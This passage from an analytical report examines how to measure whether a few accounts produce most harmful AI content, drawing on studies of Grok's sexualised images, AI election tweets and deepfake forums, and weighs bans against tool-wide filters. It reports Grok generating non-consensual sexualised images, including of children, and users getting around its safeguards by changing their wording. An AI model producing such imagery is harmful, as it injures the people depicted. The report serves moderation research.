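A short study period has a similar effect. The Grok study's 37 days are about a tenth of a year, so the 35%, 39% and 26% also apply to someone who makes ten requests at random times during a year. But if someone makes all their requests in one week, a 37-day study will usually capture either all of the requests or none.

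### Keywords, deletions and suspensions

Collecting posts by keyword captures a different proportion of each account's output. Chen and colleagues used election tweets that matched keywords about politicians, events and issues. Suppose two accounts each post 100 AI images, but one names a candidate in every caption and the other in only ten. A search for candidates' names would find 100 images from the first account and ten from the second, making two equally active accounts look unequal.

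Deleted posts are a problem because harmful posts are more likely than others to disappear. Fontana and colleagues could not analyse 1,436 of the 51,477 conversations in which Grok had generated an image, because the images were no longer available. Users may have deleted them, or X may have removed them. If these conversations were ten times as likely as the rest to be confirmed cases, there would be about 440 more cases. The top nine's share would then be about 16% if none of the additional cases were theirs and 38% if all of them were. (These are calculations made here from the published counts.)

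If a platform suspends its worst accounts and removes their posts, a researcher who collects data a month later will find less concentration than there was. Collecting posts as they appear avoids some of this error if the researcher also saves the images.

### When most flags are wrong

Chen and colleagues' text detector had an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set in which half the tweets were AI-generated. F1 combines the proportion of AI tweets that a detector catches with the proportion of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the detector flagged only 1.37% of the 24.7 million election tweets. When AI tweets are that rare, even a small error rate on human-written tweets can produce more false flags than correct ones.

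If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written tweets, about 246,000 of its 339,000 flags would be false. The true proportion of AI tweets can be estimated as:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The table assumes that the detector caught 96% of AI tweets.

| False-positive rate | Estimated share of tweets that were AI-generated | Share of flags that were wrong |
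|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 73% |

The false-positive rate on the election tweets cannot have been much above 1.4%, or the detector would have flagged more of them. The balanced test provides little evidence about which row applies below that rate. Its human-written tweets also dated from 2020, and people may have written differently in 2024.

A better check would be to run the detector on tweets the same accounts posted before ChatGPT existed, leaving out any used to train the detector. Nearly every flagged tweet would be a false positive, so the researchers could estimate the false positive rate without judging by eye whether AI wrote a tweet.

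### How errors change concentration

False positives tend to fall on accounts in proportion to how much they post. In the earlier example of 1,000 users of an image generator, the ten heaviest users made 36% of the images. If none of the images were harmful but a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, those ten users would receive about 36% of the roughly 280 flags and would look like superspreaders.

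False positives can also hide real concentration. If one more user joined and made 280 harmful images, that person would account for all the harmful images but only about half of the flags, because the rest would be false positives.

Errors that cluster by account are worse, because they don't average out. A detector may repeatedly flag somebody who writes in a stiff, formulaic style. If that person posted 2,000 tweets and the detector flagged half of them, they could rank among the top spreaders of AI text without ever using AI. Misses can cluster too, for example when someone always uses a code word that the detector doesn't recognise.

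Some tools also fail more often on harmful content. GPT-4o gave Chen and colleagues a usable answer for about 90.5% of the election images. With others, it could not download the image or declined to answer, probably because the image was sensitive. The ranking of image sharers may therefore under-represent accounts that posted sexual or violent AI images.

In the Grok study, the AI model flagged 2,643 conversations for sexualised imagery, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. The other 42% were false positives, although the model wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the conversations that were not confirmed cases. Without the review, the estimated prevalence would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

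The review could remove false positives but could not find cases the model had missed. To check for those, Fontana and colleagues examined 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. They report that the model caught about 98% of the positives in that sample and conclude that it probably missed few. But there were 47,398 unflagged conversations, so each one sampled represents about 474. If one of them was a missed case, the best estimate for the whole data set would be 474 missed cases, and the model would have caught only about 76% of all positives.

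Human reviewers make errors too. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, and their agreement scored about 0.73 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed over whether some pictures showed a real person and whether some were intimate. A single reviewer then checked all 2,643 flags, to limit the number of people exposed to disturbing images. This was reasonable, but one person's view of a borderline request can affect an account's whole total if the account repeated that request thirty times.

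For this reason, reviewers should check the top accounts a second time. The nine most active requesters on Grok had 309 cases, few enough for another person to check in full. Reviewers should also look at a sample of these accounts' unflagged posts. If they only remove false positives, and only for the top accounts, concentration will look lower than it is.

### A procedure for estimating uncertainty

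1. Check the top accounts by hand, along with a random sample of flagged and unflagged posts from everyone else. Use the random sample to estimate both error rates.
2. Resample whole accounts, not individual posts, because one account's posts tend to resemble each other. In each resample, randomly correct the unchecked labels at the estimated error rates, then recalculate the Gini coefficient and top shares. The middle 95% of the results is the basic interval.
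3. Remove the most active account and recalculate. For Group X, this reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.664 to 0.456. After a drop that large, the basic interval is probably too narrow, so publish both values.
4. Test for a power law. If it fits and the tail exponent is 2 or less, don't rely on the basic interval. Publish the estimate based on the exponent as well, and note that the ordinary figures are probably too low.
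5. If the data are a sample of posts, simulate several possible populations, sample them at the same rate and see which ones reproduce the observed counts. If the rate is unknown, as it is for Grok, try several.
6. When comparing groups or periods, use equal numbers of accounts and calculate an interval for the difference.

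## When does concentration justify acting on a few accounts?

If ten accounts post all the harmful AI content on a platform, as on the hypothetical Platform A, suspending them removes all of it without inconveniencing anyone else. But moderators have to decide whom to suspend while the harm is still happening, so they can't rely on a ranking that researchers make afterward.

### What bans could have prevented on Grok

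In the Grok counts, 839 accounts had 1,526 confirmed cases of sexualised imagery. If X had banned every account after its first confirmed case, it could have prevented at most 687 cases (45%), because each account would still have had one. If X had waited for a second case, it could have prevented at most 517 (34%), because only the 170 repeat requesters would have been banned, and they would still have had two each of their 857 cases.

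| Action | Accounts banned | Most cases it could prevent | Cases prevented per ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban after the first case | 839 | 687 (45%) | 0.8 |
| Ban after the second case | 170 | 517 (34%) | 3.0 |
| Ban all repeat requesters before they start | 170 | 857 (56%) | 5.0 |
| Ban the top nine before they start | 9 | 309 (20%) | 34.3 |

We calculated these figures from the published counts. Moderators could not apply the rules in the last two rows, because they don't know in advance who will offend. Of the two realistic rules, banning after the first case prevents more harm, but 669 of its 839 bans would have prevented nothing in the sample, because those accounts had no second case. Waiting for a second case spares those 669 accounts but allows 170 more cases.

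The share of cases prevented by banning contributors after their first case doesn't depend on concentration. The ban prevents all but one case per contributor, so the share is 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the average number of cases per contributor. It is 31% for the AI-generated misleading posts in the Community Notes data, which averaged 1.44 per author, and 92% for the celebrity models on Civitai, which averaged 12 per uploader.

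Concentration starts to matter when a platform waits for several posts before banning a user. Group X's ten users made 50 posts. Banning each user after their first post would have prevented 40 of them, the same number as in a group of ten users with five posts each. Banning each user after their fifth post would have prevented 30 posts in Group X but none in the equal group. So when a few accounts make most of the posts, a platform can check several incidents before banning anyone and still prevent much of the harm.

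The Grok figures assume that X confirms each case before the user makes another request. But someone who makes all their requests in one evening will have finished before a reviewer looks at the first. Reports from victims may not help much either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues in which, after three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, though it promptly removed images reported for copyright infringement.

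The figures also hold only if banned users don't open new accounts. CIR argues that the January paywall made it harder for them to return, because subscribers must provide billing details, but notes that they can avoid this by paying in cryptocurrency.

Two other assumptions make bans look less effective than they might be. The calculation ignores deterrence, although seeing others banned might have stopped some people from making a first request. It also treats the sample as a complete record. The earlier example of 2,040 people with five cases each would produce a sample much like the real one, but banning each person after their first case would prevent 80% of cases. So 45% is the maximum for the sampled cases, and the maximum for all of Grok's public use could be higher.

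### Removing accounts from Twitter and Facebook

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effects on a panel of more than 500,000 active users in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. The 1,361 panel members whom Twitter removed made up 0.25% of the panel and had shared nearly 25% of its misinformation, according to Research Career's *De-platform effect checked*.

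Removing those members stopped their own sharing on Twitter. To find out whether the removals also affected others, McCabe and colleagues compared people who had followed removed accounts with people who had not, before 6 January and after 12 January. Misinformation from the followers also fell, and many other people who had spread misinformation left Twitter of their own accord. But the attack itself may have changed what people were willing to share, and McCabe and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall the removals caused.

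Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They divided accounts that tweeted about Covid-19 vaccines into 25 communities and used earlier data to forecast each community's share of vaccine tweets. After the January removals, the community that included President Trump's account produced a much smaller share than forecast. But over the next two years, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from a community of right-wing influencers were 3.6 times the forecast.

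Twitter also tried a version of the ban rules above. From March 2021, its "five strikes" policy penalised accounts more severely each time they posted medical misinformation, ending in suspension. Under this policy, the community that included half of CCDH's "Disinformation Dozen" produced a smaller share of vaccine tweets than forecast. But the combined share from all vaccine-sceptical communities rose from about 25% before Twitter's vaccine misinformation policies to about 60% by the end of 2022.

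These figures are shares of vaccine tweets, so they could have risen partly because supporters of vaccination lost interest once they had been vaccinated. Broniatowski and colleagues compared sceptical communities with pro-vaccine ones, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. They report an association and don't claim that the bans caused the increase. Their study is still good evidence that banning the most prominent accounts on a topic doesn't necessarily reduce discussion of it.

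The most precise estimate comes from *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), which examined six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. The study followed 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the removed members' content. Because the removals happened at different times, the study could compare people whose organisation had already lost its core members with those whose organisation had not.

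The average amount of hateful content these people saw fell by nearly half an item per day, from 4.9. The fall remained when Thomas and Wahedi left out content by the removed members, so deleting their posts does not fully explain it. At first, the people who had viewed the most of the organisations' content saw and produced more hateful content, but this reversed within two months. Both researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which does not share the individual data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

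Facebook's investigators chose these accounts for their role in an organisation rather than how much they posted. The result supports removing organisers who hold a community together. It is weaker evidence for removing people like Grok's nine most active requesters, who may have no connection with each other and no followers who depend on them.

### Where banned users and closed communities go

None of these studies had data on what people did on other platforms. In Miller and Hendrix (2024), *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, the researcher Manoel Horta Ribeiro praised the Twitter study's methods but warned that misinformation might have increased elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, had already found something similar using data on 112,705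 Americans' browsing. While Parler, a social network popular with the American right, was offline for six weeks in early 2021, rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media rose.

Sexual deepfakes provide a more direct test for AI content. MrDeepFakes, one of the best-known websites for making and sharing them, closed on 5 May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined the combined effect of these two events on three other forums, two of them unnamed.

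For each deepfake section, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had matched its activity before the vote. They then compared each section with its control over the 23 weeks after the vote.

| Forum section | Average weekly difference from the synthetic control |
|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 posts, +111 newly active contributors |
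| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 posts, +11 newly active contributors |
| Site B, "Fakes" | +17 posts (not significant) |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | −65 posts (not significant) |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mainly moved between platforms. Their results are convincing evidence that the closure and the vote did not reduce activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that MrDeepFakes users moved to them. They did not follow individuals from one site to another, and Site A began to pull ahead of its control in mid-March, before either event. An increase of 111 contributors a week for 23 weeks is about 2,560, while MrDeepFakes had only 1,880 contributors in total. (That calculation is made here, and it may count some people twice, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated anyone who returned after two months' silence as newly active.)

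Better AI tools could have produced the same pattern, since they would have increased deepfake posts more than other pornography. This also wasn't a test of strict enforcement, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the forums were taking images down.

Displacement is probably a smaller problem when an AI company bans a user than when a website closes. Someone banned from Grok loses a tool that took no technical effort to use and was built into a large social network, and the alternatives may be harder to use or reach fewer people. But a company that reports only its own figures will count the ban as a success even if the user moves to another image generator.

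### Restricting the tool for everyone

Measures that affect every user can prevent first cases, which were 55% of the Grok total, but bans after a confirmed case cannot. If a filter had blocked 45% of the successful requests, it would have prevented as many cases as banning all 839 accounts after their first case.

Demand for such a measure was obvious in January 2026. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. X introduced the paywall on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would also refuse to edit real people into revealing clothing.

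AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the best available measure of the effect. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% in Bouchaud's earlier sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. The total number of images also fell after the paywall, so the number showing minimal attire must have fallen by a larger proportion than the share did.

The paywall is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the percentage of images showing minimal attire. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. That change alone could explain the fall only if under 10% of verified users' earlier images had shown minimal attire, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. Technical restrictions probably caused much of the fall, although the trend may also have been fading. The second measurement covers only two days.

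Fontana and colleagues still found confirmed cases throughout their study period, from 19 February to 27 March. Their figure of about 3% counts only explicit requests to sexualise a real person, so it doesn't mean the problem had shrunk further from 10%.

Users may also have adapted to the January restrictions. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis afterward but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Only 5% of the later confirmed cases involved swapping clothes for swimwear, while 28% involved requests for a particular costume. Without a similar breakdown from before January, nobody can tell whether users switched to costumes because the filter blocked bikinis.

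Repeated wording makes some misuse easy to filter. X could have stopped everyone from using the phrases that recur in CIR's one-hour sample, with little effect on users who were not misusing Grok. But CIR's analysts found two ways around Grok's safeguards in only 15 minutes. The restrictions on Grok within X also did not cover its separate app and website, where people could still make more explicit images.

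Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, compared acting on a few accounts with acting on all users in a simulation based on 10.5 million tweets about the 2020 US election. Banning verified accounts after they had joined in three separate false stories reduced total engagement with misinformation by about 13%. A prompt that made everyone 5% less likely to share misinformation reduced engagement by about 15%. Combining modest versions of several measures, including bans, reduced it by 53%. These results come from a model, and the estimate for bans is imprecise (2% to 23%), but they show why a small change in everyone's behaviour can match the removal of prominent offenders.

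For Grok, a filter can stop a casual first request, while bans can stop the people who keep looking for wording that gets past it. X and its sister company xAI have used both. NDTV's *X Blocks Posts, Deletes Accounts In Big Move Over Grok Obscenity* reports that X deleted 600 accounts after complaints from the Indian government, and Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI sued one man.

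Acting against users does not settle whether the company is also responsible. Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's owner, SpaceX, in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states accuse the company of deliberately giving Grok weak safeguards to attract users. The sample includes 669 one-time requesters, so a few persistent offenders cannot fully explain what Grok produced.

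### When counts pick out the wrong accounts

Counting cases gives each one equal weight, however harmful it is. Conger and colleagues report that CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from around New Year. Ranking users by count would place someone who made one of these images below someone who put an adult celebrity in a revealing costume five times, though few people would consider the first user less harmful.

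If researchers give serious cases more weight, even a few can change the ranking. Suppose one serious case counts as much as 100 ordinary ones. Four one-time requesters with a serious case each would together score 400, while the nine most active requesters would together score 309 if all their cases were ordinary. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, so a report should show results for several weights alongside the unweighted count. A platform shouldn't wait for a second case when the first is serious enough.

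Some people contribute to harm without producing much of it. On 4chan, providers gave others advice on making sexual deepfakes, which a count of images would miss. Many of the requests CIR collected were nearly identical, so some users were probably copying a prompt someone else had written. The person who wrote it may have used it only once.

An account with many flagged requests may belong to someone who has done nothing wrong. A safety researcher may send hundreds of harmful requests to test a system. A CIR staff member tested Grok's website by asking it to edit a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini, and it did. A log of that request would look like evidence of a serious crime. A victim who repeatedly uploads abusive images of herself to ask whether they are fake could also attract many flags.

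Detection errors put heavy users at particular risk. The AI model in the Grok study had a 2.3% false-positive rate. If errors fell at random, an innocent user with 100 image conversations would have a 90% chance of at least one false flag and a 67% chance of at least two. A platform that banned people automatically after two flags would therefore ban most such users. Human review would prevent many of these mistakes, but it takes time, which rules out the instant bans assumed above. The platform could block the account from generating images while someone checks.

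### Why a lower Gini coefficient is not a safety goal

A company might be tempted to aim for a lower Gini coefficient to show progress. If X had banned every account after its first confirmed case, the coefficient among requesters would have fallen from about 0.4 to 0, and the number of cases by up to 45%.

But the coefficient can also fall because harm has spread. If another 10,000 people had each obtained one sexualised image from Grok, the number of cases would have risen from 1,526 to 11,526, while the coefficient would have dropped to about 0.06. The coefficient would also fall if a few prolific users divided their requests among many accounts, which would not reduce the harm.

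Top shares can be just as misleading when used as targets. If X had stopped all 669 one-time requesters and nobody else, cases would have fallen by 44%, but the top nine's share would have risen from 20% to 36%. A company should use concentration to decide which measures to try, then judge those measures by the number of cases, the number of victims and the severity of the harm, after allowing for regression to the mean.
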